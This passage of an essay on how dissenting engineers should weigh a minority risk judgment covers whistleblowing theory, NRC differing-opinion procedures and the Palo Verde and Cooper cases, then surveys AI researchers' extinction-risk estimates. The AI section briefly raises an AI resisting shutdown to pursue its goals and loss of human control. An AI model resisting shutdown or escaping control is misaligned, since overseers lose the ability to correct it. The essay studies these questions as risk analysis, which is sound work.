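- there is strong evidence that going public will prevent the harm.

A minority judgment seems unable to meet the demand for convincing evidence. In the invented example, nine competent engineers disagree with the dissenter. If they are reasonable and impartial and have seen all her evidence, they are the kind of observers De George had in mind, so she fails his test by definition.

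But the nine may not be impartial, since they have a launch to get ready, and they may not have seen everything she has. She may not even need to convince anyone of her 10%. A 1% chance of failure was enough to justify a delay that was certain to prevent it, so an observer who accepts the majority's estimate can still agree that the company should delay. Alison, in Pritchard's nuclear case, couldn't prove that the plant was unsafe, but she could show any impartial engineer the narrower point that a calculation was missing.

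De George has no such test of evidence for when people are permitted to go public. His first condition requires that the harm "will be done", but most safety judgments are about probabilities, and a dissenter can't know in advance whether she meets that condition. She may sincerely think she does and go public on a weak case. On the invented figures used earlier, going public was worthwhile only if the chance of failure was above 12.5%, so exhausting the company's internal channels wouldn't by itself make going public worthwhile.

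One objection to the evidence condition is that it excuses silence when evidence is hard to obtain. If an engineer has to warn the public only when she has documented proof, a company can relieve her of that duty by never collecting any, since companies usually control the laboratories and the test budget. Before the Challenger launch, Boisjoly and a colleague had been trying for months to get data on cold O-rings. The maker of the new consumer product declined to run more tests.

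A defender could reply that the condition applies only to going public, which can do a lot of damage if she is wrong, and doesn't excuse her from asking for the missing test. That is true, but it leaves nobody obliged to warn the public of a danger that the company has avoided measuring. Treating the company's refusal as evidence also would help. An impartial observer who can't tell whether a product is dangerous may still be convinced that a cheap test was worth running and that the company had no good reason to refuse it.

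*Ethics and the organizational person* defends De George against several critics and argues that engineers have no greater duty to put public safety first than other employees in their position. The article concedes that he made a serious logical mistake, but defends the spirit of his approach because such questions rarely have neat necessary and sufficient conditions. On this reading, his evidence condition warns against going public on a hunch but doesn't justify keeping quiet whenever proof is missing.

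### Davis on complicity

Davis, in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, argues that the standard theory of whistleblowing, associated with De George, doesn't fit the facts. Whistleblowers often suffer serious consequences, sometimes reveal wrongs that involve no physical harm, and frequently fail to prevent anything. If the purpose of whistleblowing is to prevent harm without undue sacrifice by the whistleblower, it is hard to see why many of them had a duty to do it.

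Davis bases the duty on complicity instead. A member of an organisation should disclose its wrongdoing if she would otherwise take part in it, even if disclosure prevents no harm. Critics reply that he has misunderstood the standard theory and misread cases such as Challenger.

Davis's approach is an improvement when managers are hiding a known fault, because an engineer doesn't have to show that speaking out will work. It helps a minority dissenter much less, because her colleagues sincerely think the system is safe, and on the Board's view an honest difference of opinion isn't wrongdoing. She could answer that launching a dangerous system is wrong even if everyone means well, but then she has to show that the system is dangerous, which brings back the problem of evidence. Complicity gives her a good reason not to sign a safety statement she doesn't believe, but a weaker reason to call a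 newspaper.

### When there is a duty to object

An overruled engineer can tell her colleagues at the meeting that she disagrees before she considers going to the press. Lackey's *The Duty to Object* (2018) defines an objection as an assertion made to correct the record. The speaker doesn't have to expect anyone to accept it, and may only want her dissent noted. So the engineer can't excuse her silence by saying that her colleagues have made up their minds.

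The possibility of being wrong doesn't excuse an engineer's silence either. Lackey imagines one person who knows that a colleague committed plagiarism and says so, and another who has compelling but misleading evidence that somebody fabricated the charge. Lackey thinks the second person should object, because they can't tell their situation from one in which the charge is false. Similarly, an engineer with good evidence of a fault that doesn't exist has as much reason to speak up as an engineer with good evidence of a real one.

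Nobody can object to everything, so Lackey compares the duty to voice objections with the duty of charity, which leaves people some choice about when and how much to give. But sometimes there is no choice, as in her example of a cancer researcher who hears someone at a conference speak hopefully about a treatment. The researcher has tried it for three years and found it ineffective and often harmful, so she has to say so. An engineer who is the only person to have seen a worrying test result is in much the same position.

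Lackey thinks the duty belongs to a group, and that each member's share depends on what the others do. If three people hear a false remark and one corrects it, the other two can usually keep quiet. If nobody speaks, each has more reason to. A person's share is also larger if the stakes are high, or if she has expertise, authority or a secure job. In Pritchard's case, the committee's senior members therefore had a greater duty than Alison to ask for the missing calculation. Reynolds took up her point, but the others ignored it, so she still had a duty to press it.

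In *Silence and Objecting*, Lackey (2018) adds that silence often doesn't mean agreement. People also keep quiet because they are shy or distracted, lack power, or are saving their objections for something else. They have some reason to save them, because one person who raises 35 objections soon gets a reputation as a complainer, while 35 people who raise one each do not.

Aird points out in *Objecting and quiescing, Aptly* that philosophers have written more about when to object than about what makes an objection good. The NSPE board gives some practical advice in Case 88-5, about an engineer who accepted changes to her design after raising her concerns only once. It thought she should have explained her reasons clearly and drawn those who disagreed into a serious technical debate, without questioning her employer's motives.

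### Objecting and prevailing

An engineer can fulfill the duty to object even if management overrules him. The NSPE board considered the case of a quality-control engineer at a computer chip plant whose supervisor wanted to let more defective chips through. It concluded that the engineer had done his duty once his concerns had reached management and he had heard its response, whatever management decided.

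The Board asks more of an engineer when someone's safety is at stake, which it wasn't in the chip plant. In Case 84-5, an engineer recommended keeping a full-time representative on a building site because the construction would be dangerous. The client said this would cost too much, and the engineer carried on without protest. The Board thought he should have insisted, or else refused to continue. Even so, his duty covered only his own conduct. He didn't have to make sure the client hired a representative, just as B's engineers in Case 65-12 didn't have to stop anyone else from building the machine.

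A duty to prevail would require much more than a duty to object and ask for a check. An engineer who believed a system was dangerous would have to keep escalating until someone stopped the launch, and perhaps disable the equipment if nothing else worked. Mistaken dissenters would have the same duty, because they can't tell that they are mistaken. If 20 out of 100 dissenters were right, the other 80 would have to do everything they could to stop sound systems. With only a duty to object and ask for a check, those 80 would cause some unnecessary checks.

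However, organisations may ignore some of the 20, as Thiokol's managers set aside Boisjoly's objections before the Challenger launch. The duty to object therefore does the most good where someone else, such as an internal review panel, has a duty to answer.

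## Formal procedures for reviewing a dissenting view

At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an engineer who disagrees with a technical decision can require the agency to answer her in writing. She can object while a document is still a draft, a step called non-concurrence, or file a differing professional opinion once the agency has settled its position. She can use either route whether her managers have overruled her or her fellow engineers think she is wrong.

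### From a draft to the final appeal

The NRC set out the steps in its 2023 directive and sharply shortened the timetable in March 2026. An employee first raises her concern with her supervisor or another manager. If that doesn't resolve the concern and the document in question is still a draft, she can decline to concur and give her reasons, but she can't veto the document. Harrison (2018), in *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, noted that a manager with a "compelling reason" could sign a document before anyone had finished evaluating an employee's objection.

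The objection can still reach the people who make the final decision, which didn't happen the night before the Challenger launch. In a recent paper on reactor inspections, NRC staff told the agency's commissioners that they had considered a non-concurrence about how inspectors separate minor findings from more serious ones. *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026) records that the commissioners approved revised criteria for separating these findings in March 2026.

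Once an agency's position is final, a dissenter can file a differing professional opinion. She describes the position, explains why she disagrees, and says what the agency should do instead and what could happen if it keeps its position. She also rates the issue's urgency, safety significance and complexity as high, medium or low. An official then screens the filing and may try to settle the matter informally. He can reject the filing if the agency has already dealt with the same issue and she has no significant new information.

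If the dissenter goes ahead with the filing, a panel reviews it. The panel normally has three members, one of them chosen from a list she can supply. No member should have authority over her, and as far as possible none should have helped to form the position she is contesting. The members first agree with her on a written summary of the issues, so that they answer the concern she raised. They should ignore her qualifications and possible motives, so that they focus on the test results and calculations rather than on how many people disagree with her or how senior those people are.

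The panel only gives advice. The head of the office or region that issued the document, or a deputy, normally makes the decision, so the person who rules on her objection may manage the people whose work she has criticised. The decision-maker has to explain the decision in writing. She can then appeal to the agency's executive director for operations, or to the commissioners if her office reports to them. The appeal doesn't require a second panel, and its result is final. Contractors can file an opinion but can't appeal.

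Under the 2023 timetable, the agency aimed to decide a case within 135 business days, or about six months, and an appeal within another 77. When the case closes, the employee says whether she wants the file made public. Managers decide what to release and can remove her name if she asks. The agency keeps the file for 30 years.

A dissenting employee who loses the review has to carry out any work that follows from the decision, even if she disagrees with it. This is hard to reconcile with the NSPE board's view in Case 65-12 that engineers should refuse to work on a machine they believe is unsafe. She still has a separate right to take a safety concern to the agency's inspector general, the US Office of Special Counsel or Congress.

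### NASA and other organisations

Harrison compared the NRC's procedures with those of NASA, the FAA's air traffic organisation, the drug centre of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the drug company Pfizer.

NASA separates authority over a programme from authority over technical questions, which lets an engineer take a technical dispute to someone who isn't also responsible for the schedule. Thiokol had no such protection when Mason told its vice president of engineering to think like a manager. At the NRC, the Office of Enforcement runs the dissent procedures, but the office or region concerned decides the technical question.

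NASA also lets people dissent anonymously. The NRC's 2023 directive doesn't cover fully anonymous filings, but a manager can file for an employee and pass messages between her and the panel. Complete anonymity protects her better, but makes it harder for reviewers to ask what she meant or show her their answer. The NRC's compromise seems better for a concern about a specific test result, provided she can find a manager she trusts.

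NASA, the FDA and Pfizer each had an ombudsman, someone who helps people resolve disputes informally. Harrison recommended that the NRC use one too. Many of the problems he heard about came from poor communication, and he thought a skilled mediator would do more good than any of his other proposals. A mediator would help most when the two sides have misunderstood each other. If they really disagree about how likely a valve is to fail, a mediator can do little more than make sure each side has seen the other's data.

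The FAA's air traffic organisation accepted only non-concurrences about "serious operational or legal concerns" or substantial flaws in a process. NRC managers preferred to let staff raise almost anything and then spend less effort on minor issues. The NRC managers' approach seems wiser, because it may not be clear that a concern is serious until somebody has looked at it.

None of this shows whether NASA's route produces better decisions. According to Harrison, NASA measured the route's performance only through questions in its safety culture surveys. A procedure also can't guarantee that the person in charge has an open mind. The NASA administrator had already accepted the decision to fly Artemis II before meeting critics of its heat shield.

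### How often dissent changes a decision

Few people use the NRC's procedure. From 2004 to late 2014, NRC employees filed 28 differing professional opinions, and managers decided 24 of them. In an agency-wide survey, 15% of employees said they would be unwilling to file one. When asked whether filing could affect a person's career, 18% of those who answered thought it could and 46% were unsure, so only about a third seemed confident that filing was safe.

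People who had filed were more positive. The NRC surveyed the 12 who still worked there, and nine replied. All nine thought management had heard their views, eight thought the panel was knowledgeable and impartial, and seven thought the process had added something to the final decision. Six had received an award. But employees who thought the agency had punished them for dissenting would be more likely to have left before the survey, so the nine may have had better experiences than most who filed.

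There doesn't seem to be a published count of how often a filing changed a decision. NRC's *Differing Professional Views or Opinions* (2002) comes closest. A special panel read the files of all 47 cases since the previous panel's review in 1994, looking for employees who deserved recognition. It recommended awards for two people whose filings had changed and improved regulatory decisions. It thought five others deserved letters of commendation, and found that six more had already received enough recognition.

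At least two of the 47 filings (4%) changed a decision, and 13 (28%) made a contribution that the panel considered worth recognising. The true share of changed decisions could be higher, because the panel was choosing people to reward, not counting outcomes. Even an exact count wouldn't show how often the dissenters were right, since managers can reject a correct objection or accept a mistaken one.

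Harrison could confirm complaints about slowness from the NRC's tracking data, but found nothing there specific to the other complaints he had collected. People who filed objections mostly complained that the procedures didn't work well, while those who decided the cases mostly complained about the effort involved. Many of the people he interviewed agreed that the NRC should keep the procedures even if they never changed a decision, because it valued giving staff a formal answer. That is a good reason to hear objections, but a formal answer alone is unlikely to satisfy an engineer who thinks a reactor is dangerous.

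The agency could learn more from its files if dissenters gave probabilities, because nobody can later check a rating of "high" safety significance. But with only 28 filings in ten years, it would take a long time to find out whether their estimates were accurate.

### Palo Verde and Cooper

Two disputes in the same NRC region show what panels can settle. Dave Lochbaum described both on the blog of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that campaigns on nuclear safety, and he was very critical of the agency.

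The first case began when one of two emergency diesel generators exploded during a test at Unit 3 of the Palo Verde plant. The reactor's licence let it run for up to ten days with one generator out of service. The repairs would take much longer, so the owner asked the NRC to extend the limit to 21 days and then to 62, and the NRC approved both requests.

Troy Pruett, who oversaw the agency's inspectors at plants in the region, filed two differing professional opinions. He argued that the approvals had departed from the NRC's regulations, procedures and usual practice. Lochbaum (2017) reported in *NRC's Decision Making* that management chose three of the panel's four members and Pruett nominated the fourth. The panel was divided but concluded that the approvals had been justified, and they stood.

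Its report nevertheless supported much of what Pruett had said:

- NRC guidance told staff not to review requests to run for more than 14 days with a generator out of service, and they hadn't explained why they did so.
- The owner's calculation of the risk assumed that all the other emergency equipment would work perfectly.
- Staff hadn't independently checked the owner's calculations before the first approval.
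- In 2015 the owner of another plant, DC Cook, had asked for 65 days in what looked like the same situation, and the NRC had refused.

Lochbaum couldn't understand how a panel that made 18 observations of this kind could decide that Pruett was wrong. One possible answer is that staff can handle a request badly and still reach an acceptable decision. If the second generator was very reliable, running for 62 days might have been safe even if the paperwork was poor. But the owner's calculation was part of the evidence that the generator was reliable, and the panel had found a serious weakness in it. The majority needed a corrected calculation or some other reason to be confident.

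The split vote isn't very informative either, because Lochbaum didn't say which members disagreed. If Pruett's nominee supported him and management's three choices supported management, the result may reflect who picked the panel more than the evidence about the generator. One nominee can't outvote the other members but can make sure they hear the dissenter's best arguments.

A review that took six months, the goal in the 2023 directive, would also end too late to make this reactor safer, because a 62-day permission would have expired about four months earlier. It could still improve the guidance for the next request.

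In August 2017, NRC inspectors reported five violations at the Cooper nuclear plant in Nebraska, and an NRC employee objected that the plant hadn't broken any rule. According to *Obstruction of Injustice* (Lochbaum, 2018), a three-person panel disagreed at least in part with four of the five findings. In one case, inspectors had faulted the owner for failing to spot trends in quality problems, but the regulation they cited didn't require it to look for trends. In another, they said the owner hadn't reported a safety hazard, but it had already done so under a different rule. The panel agreed with the fifth finding, which was about monitoring the emergency generators.

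The Cooper case shows that a minority can be less worried than the majority, as was the adviser who wanted to store the swine flu vaccine. It also shows that persuading the panel may not be enough. Almost four months after the panel reported, Lochbaum could find no sign that the regional office had withdrawn the findings or defended them. He had received the report in the post before the case closed, so the office may not have finished.

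The same envelope held another panel's report, on the Columbia plant. That panel agreed with a dissenter that the NRC had been too lenient when it closed a safety issue and returned the plant to normal oversight without proper justification.

Much of the argument in these cases was about whether staff had followed the rules. A panel can settle that by reading the regulation and the file, but reading them won't settle how likely a second generator is to fail during the next 62 days. Three new experts can check the assumptions and repeat the calculation, but if the data are thin, they may be as divided as everyone else.

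### What a panel's verdict is worth

Suppose the engineer in the invented example asks for a panel that would uphold 80% of correct objections and 20% of mistaken ones. Her pooled estimate of 1.9% implies a one-in-ten chance that her original figure is right, so the panel has a 26% chance of upholding her objection.

| Panel's verdict | Chance that her 10% is right | Revised chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
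| Upholds her objection | 31% | 3.8% |
| Rejects it | 3% | 1.2% |

Even if this fairly accurate panel agrees with her, she is still probably wrong, because her objection was so unlikely to be correct in the first place. But the company should now order a delay, because the 3.8% chance that she is right is well above the 1.7% threshold for a delay that works half the time.

If the panel rejects a dissenter's objection, she should lower her estimate of the risk, and the panel's reasons matter more than the vote. Nine colleagues who each put the risk at 1% have told her very little about why. If the panel's report explains why the worrying test result doesn't apply to this system, she can check the explanation and raise any mistake she finds on appeal. If she finds none, she has a much better reason than before to accept the majority's figure.

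These numbers apply only if the panel examines the evidence for itself. If its members rely on the summary that her nine colleagues used, she learns little from their verdict.

### The 2026 reform

The NRC now wants much faster answers. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) gives the new targets, which took effect in March:

| Procedure | Earlier time, in business days | New target |
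|---|---|---|
| Non-concurrence | 59 (historical figure) | 11 to 15 |
| Differing professional opinion | 135 (goal, not always met) | 11 to 21 |

A new screening tool ranks each issue by its safety significance, and the agency spends more effort on higher-ranked issues. Staff first check whether the agency has dealt with the same issue before. The people who review a dissent now work on nothing else until they finish. Previously, they had to fit the review around their normal jobs.

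The ADVANCE Act of 2024 and a presidential order prompted the change. In the act, Congress told the NRC to keep a dissent's effect on the agency's decisions and schedules in proportion to the safety significance of the issue. The order required the agency to be more efficient. Mike King, the NRC's executive director for operations, told Nuclear News that staff use the procedures at most about ten times a year, that cases had been slow, and that many weren't very important for safety. He said the reform wouldn't make reviews less thorough.

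There is a good case for matching the effort to the importance of the issue, as Harrison had already recommended. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) argued that the agency should hear differing views without letting them consume disproportionate resources. Whether inspectors at Cooper cited the right regulation probably didn't need as much effort as the risk of running Palo Verde with one generator. Dissenters also want quick answers. One told the 2002 review that taking more than 60 days sent the message that an issue wasn't important.

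The speed of the review also matters. In the invented example, using the panel to decide whether to delay lowers the average cost, compared with delaying straight away, by about 19% of the cost of a delay. If the launch has to wait for the panel and waiting costs the company in proportion to the time, a review that takes more than about a fifth as long as the delay isn't worth having.

But the panel's value falls quickly if rushing makes it less accurate. If it upheld only 60% of correct objections and 40% of mistaken ones, it would be worth less than 0.02 of a delay. In 2002, several managers said the target of 49 calendar days for the first stage of review was too short for complex cases. The special panel agreed and recommended allowing up to 120 days. The new maximum of 21 business days is about 29 calendar days. Reviewers can do more in that time if they have no other work, but they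 may still have to wait for a test or an outside expert. In the 2023 directive, the NRC warned against a "schedule-driven process" that ignored how significant and complex an issue was.

The agency first tried the new process on two cases, which took an average of 7.5 business days. Both were non-concurrences, so they didn't test the new limit for differing professional opinions. The average also doesn't measure whether the answers were right.

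Another difficulty with the screening tool is that someone has to judge how important an objection is before anyone has reviewed it, and the dissenter and her colleagues often disagree about its importance. In the invented example, a screener who asked the nine engineers would hear that the chance of failure was only 1% and might give the objection a low priority. He should also ask how bad a failure would be, since with these stakes even a 1% chance can justify a delay.

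The agency also has fewer experienced people to put on panels. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators in May 2026 that it had lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired 59, according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*. Many of those who left were senior experts. In Grist's *DOGE goes nuclear*, former NRC chair Allison Macfarlane warned that "the safety culture is under threat". She was talking about political pressure on the agency in general, not the new dissent rules, but staff who fear for their jobs are less likely to file an objection under any timetable.

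The NRC could test whether its faster reviews are less accurate by giving a few of those cases to a second panel that has more time and does not know the first panel's answer, and seeing how often the two panels disagree.

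## How far AI researchers' risk estimates diverge

AI researchers' estimates of the probability that AI will kill everyone cover almost the whole range from 0 to 100%. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, thinks the probability is effectively zero, while Roman Yampolskiy, another computer scientist, puts it at 99% (Field, 2025, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*). AI researchers can't settle this disagreement by looking up a regulation or repeating a calculation, as a panel usually can when NRC staff disagree about a reactor.

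Most AI researchers' risk estimates fall between the extremes. Whether a researcher is in the minority therefore depends on which colleagues she compares herself with and exactly what they were estimating.

### The large surveys

The research group AI Impacts has run the best-known surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading journals and conference proceedings. One question was how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) gives the median of the 1,321 answers as 5% and the mean as 16.2%. The mean is much higher because some researchers gave very high figures.

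Grace and colleagues report that 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from highly advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, and that nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

AI Impacts asked again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, reports a median estimate of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, and 26% gave at least a 25% chance.

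The median doubled from 5% to 10% between the two rounds, but opinion probably changed less than that suggests. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump that far when only a few change their minds. The mean rose by about two percentage points. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, had already given estimates of at least 10%.

Only about a tenth of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2024 replied. The 51% who gave at least a 10% chance are about 760 people, out of nearly 20,000 invited. Researchers who worry about AI may be more likely to answer a survey about its future, which would make the field look more worried than it is. However, AI Impacts thinks the sample underrepresents researchers from the leading AI companies, since those companies now publish less in the venues where it looked for names.

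Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports on a newer, much smaller poll, in which the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in October 2026. About 30% thought it very plausible that an AI able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 33% thought it somewhat plausible. Nearly half still expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. Because "very plausible" isn't a probability, the poll can't show whether the median has moved since 2024.

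Researchers can also give extinction a 10% chance and still be more concerned about something else. Portfolio mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. In the AI Impacts survey, 83% were substantially or extremely concerned about AI helping to spread false information, compared with 46% about a powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

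### Do people worry because they know more?

Severin Field tried to find out why experts disagree so much. He emailed his survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, and 111 took part. About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers.

Field asked participants how well they knew four ideas from machine learning and four from AI safety. He also asked whether they agreed with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Participants then read a short, randomly assigned passage and rated the statements again.

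The people who knew least about AI safety were also the least worried. Field's list of ideas included scalable oversight, which means ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Only 15% of those who knew this idea well or fairly well thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. The list also included instrumental convergence, the prediction that AI systems with very different goals will pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. 21% knew this idea well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it.

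Field suggests that many sceptics have never encountered the arguments for concern, rather than having rejected them. This is plausible. Someone may well think an off switch solves the problem if they have never come across the argument that an AI might resist being turned off because it can't achieve its goal once it is off.

But researchers may read safety papers and learn the vocabulary because they already find AI frightening, while those who find the subject silly don't bother. Similarly, people who can explain what a "grand trine" is probably believe in astrology more than people who can't, but this isn't evidence for astrology.

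The link is also fairly weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, so each accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. Part of this correlation may come from the safety researchers, who were unusual on both measures. There were only about ten of them, mostly from the fellowship programme that supported Field's study. The more worried respondents also knew slightly less about machine learning, which sceptics can cite in their favour.

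An experiment can help separate the two explanations. In Field's experiment, the passages barely changed anyone's mind, which is slight evidence against the idea that knowledge raises concern. But participants read for only five minutes, and studying the subject for months might affect them differently.

Kestin and Soares tested a longer exposure to the arguments. In March 2026, Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk at Harvard arguing that sufficiently advanced AI could cause human extinction, then answered objections from Kestin and the audience. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. Before the talk, people who knew the arguments well were not significantly more worried than those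 who didn't.

So hearing the case for concern can make newcomers more worried, at least briefly. This fits Field's explanation, but these people had chosen to attend a talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and half of them already put the risk at 40% or higher. The result also shows only that the talk was persuasive, since a good speaker can raise an audience's estimate whether or not the danger is real.

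Both explanations are probably partly right. A better test would follow students from before they had heard of AI safety and record whether they became worried before or after they chose to study it. Meanwhile, a researcher whose colleagues give low estimates can ask whether they know the argument that convinced her. If a colleague has never heard it, his estimate is very little evidence about whether it is sound.

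### Two months of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a structured debate between 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, all of whom knew the arguments. The worried group were all experts in relevant subjects, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%, about 167 times lower.

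Neither side of the FRI debate changed its view much, as *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI from a popular podcast, also notes. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) is the peer-reviewed account of the debate. The debate and the podcast analysis both suggest that people differ mainly in what they expect AI to do and why, and much less in their moral values.

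A Vox article quoted on the blog Ethical Psychology concludes that missing information can't explain the disagreement, because the participants had heard so much from the other side. This weakens Field's explanation, but perhaps not by much. FRI picked people who disagreed strongly, so they may have been unusually hard to persuade. The debate doesn't show how a typical NeurIPS author would respond to an argument she hadn't heard before.

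Philosophers who favour conciliation might say that both groups should have moved a long way. Even if the groups had accepted a midpoint, they would have had to agree on how to calculate it. Averaging 20% and 0.12% as probabilities gives about 10%, while averaging their log-odds gives 1.7%. The choice of formula matters far more here than it did for the ten engineers.

### Who counts as a peer?

The researcher can compare herself with at least three groups: machine learning researchers in general, safety staff at AI companies, and trained forecasters. If she puts the risk by 2100 at 20%, she would be typical of FRI's worried group, but FRI's sceptics would think her wildly alarmist. Roughly a quarter of published researchers gave a figure at least that high in 2024, though their estimates had no deadline.

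Thousands of machine learning researchers at many institutions know how to build these systems. But someone who has spent ten years on image recognition may never have thought about how to control a system more capable than herself. Field quotes Yampolskiy's comparison to software developers, who aren't necessarily security experts.

Safety staff have thought about that question, and they can often study models before anyone else. But many took the job because they were already worried, and they discuss the subject with each other every day, so their opinions are far from independent. Their incentives also conflict, since an alarming estimate makes the company's product sound powerful, while a reassuring one makes it easier to sell.

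Forecasters have records that anyone can check, which neither of the other groups has on this subject. But most of those records concern events within a few months or years, and AI has already surprised them. The You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters in a 2022 FRI tournament gave only a 9.7% probability to AI benchmark results that did occur. This suggests that they underestimated the pace of progress, but it doesn't show that they were wrong about extinction, because an AI can improve faster than expected and still be controllable.

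No group is the best judge of every part of the question. The researcher could ask machine learning experts how soon an AI could do her job, safety staff whether anyone could control it, and forecasters how often governments and companies respond to a danger in time. She might then find she disagrees with her colleagues about only one of these, which would be much easier to discuss than a single estimate of the chance that AI ends the world.

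### A minority in the field, a majority in the office

In September 2026, two senior researchers at the AI company Anthropic publicly supported Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just resigned with a warning about AI. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, quotes both. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, wrote of the chance that AI kills all humans: "I personally think it is greater than 10 percent within the next decade." Samuel Marks, who leads another of its safety teams, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

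Hubinger was much more worried than the typical respondent to the 2024 survey, although his figure is similar to its 10% median. His estimate was for everyone dying within ten years, whereas AI Impacts also counted severe disempowerment and set no deadline. If Marks is right, views like Hubinger's may be common at Anthropic even though they are unusual in the field, so a researcher there who put the risk at 0.1% might be in the minority.

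Marks was speaking for himself and gave no figures. If senior staff do worry more, they may have seen things that junior staff haven't. But the people who joined a safety-minded company early may have been the most worried to begin with, and they would now hold many of the senior jobs. In that case, the pattern would reflect who joined Anthropic more than how dangerous AI is.

Opinions also seem to vary between companies. Coxon, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, thought Anthropic's staff understood the risks well and that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". According to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he also said that many executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press. If so, their public statements understate the level of worry inside the companies.

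SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports on interviews published by Palisade Research, a non-profit. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50%, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. Palisade admits that its sample isn't representative, because it found people through its own contacts and many of them work on safety. The interviews therefore show that some well-informed people hold these views, but they can't be used to estimate how many do.

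### LeCun as the dissenter

LeCun's position is almost the reverse of the invented example. He puts the risk below 1%, while the median researcher in the 2024 survey put it at 10%. If Hubinger should lower his estimate because superforecasters disagree with him, then LeCun may also need to raise his because so many machine learning researchers disagree with him.

LeCun is probably in a minority in putting the risk near zero, but many researchers share a milder version of his opinion. In Field's survey, 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Only 27% thought that existing methods could produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Field defined as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists. A sceptic can be in the minority about the size of the risk even though most colleagues accept one of the main reasons for doubting it.

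That reason may be losing support. In the Cybernews poll, 22% of researchers thought AGI already existed, though by a less demanding definition, and 52% thought reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough. Sceptics whose low estimates depend on AGI being far away should raise those estimates if they come to think it is close. They have less reason to do so if they also think AGI would be easy to control.

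If Hubinger is wrong, he has raised a false alarm, while an error by LeCun would have contributed to missing a real danger. But LeCun should face the same questions about his evidence and independence as the engineer who put the risk at 10%.

### Why these estimates are hard to check

A company can test an engineer's 10% risk estimate by tracking the outcomes of many similar systems. No one can test an estimate of extinction risk this way, because extinction happens at most once. Even reaching 2100 without a catastrophe wouldn't settle the FRI debate between the 20% and 0.12% estimates. Someone who began by thinking the two were equally likely to be right should still give the 20% estimate a 44% chance of having been right.

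People also use different definitions of disaster. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call a risk catastrophic if it affects about a tenth of the world's population but allows for eventual recovery, and existential if humanity could never recover its full potential. Other researchers set the bar elsewhere:

| Who made the estimate | Estimate | Event | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published AI researchers, 2024 | 10% (median) | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No limit |
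| FRI's worried group, 2023 | 20% | Existential catastrophe | By 2100 |
| FRI's sceptics, 2023 | 0.12% | Existential catastrophe | By 2100 |
| Hubinger, 2026 | Above 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years |
| 272 experts, 2025 | Above 10% for each of 18 risks | For example, over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses | Five years |

A single bad hurricane can cause $100 billion in losses, so the bottom row, from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is less alarming than it looks. The experts also made those estimates assuming business as usual. When they assumed that people would take practical precautions, the number of risks above 10% fell from 18 to five. So two people can give very different estimates because only one expects governments and companies to act on warnings.

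Some warnings include no number. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Readers could take "meaningful risk" to mean a 2% chance or a 40% chance.

Risk estimates also depend heavily on the period they cover. A 10% risk over the next decade would grow to about 54% by 2100 if every later decade carried the same risk, but would stay at 10% if all the danger came in the first ten years. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reports that even some sceptics see a real chance of an AI catastrophe within 1,000 years, so part of their disagreement with the worried group is about when it might happen.

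However, researchers don't always seem to take the time period into account. IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity* reports that the typical answer in the 2023 survey was 5% whether or not the question set a limit of 100 years. Respondents may have thought that any catastrophe would come within a century, or simply picked a small round number.

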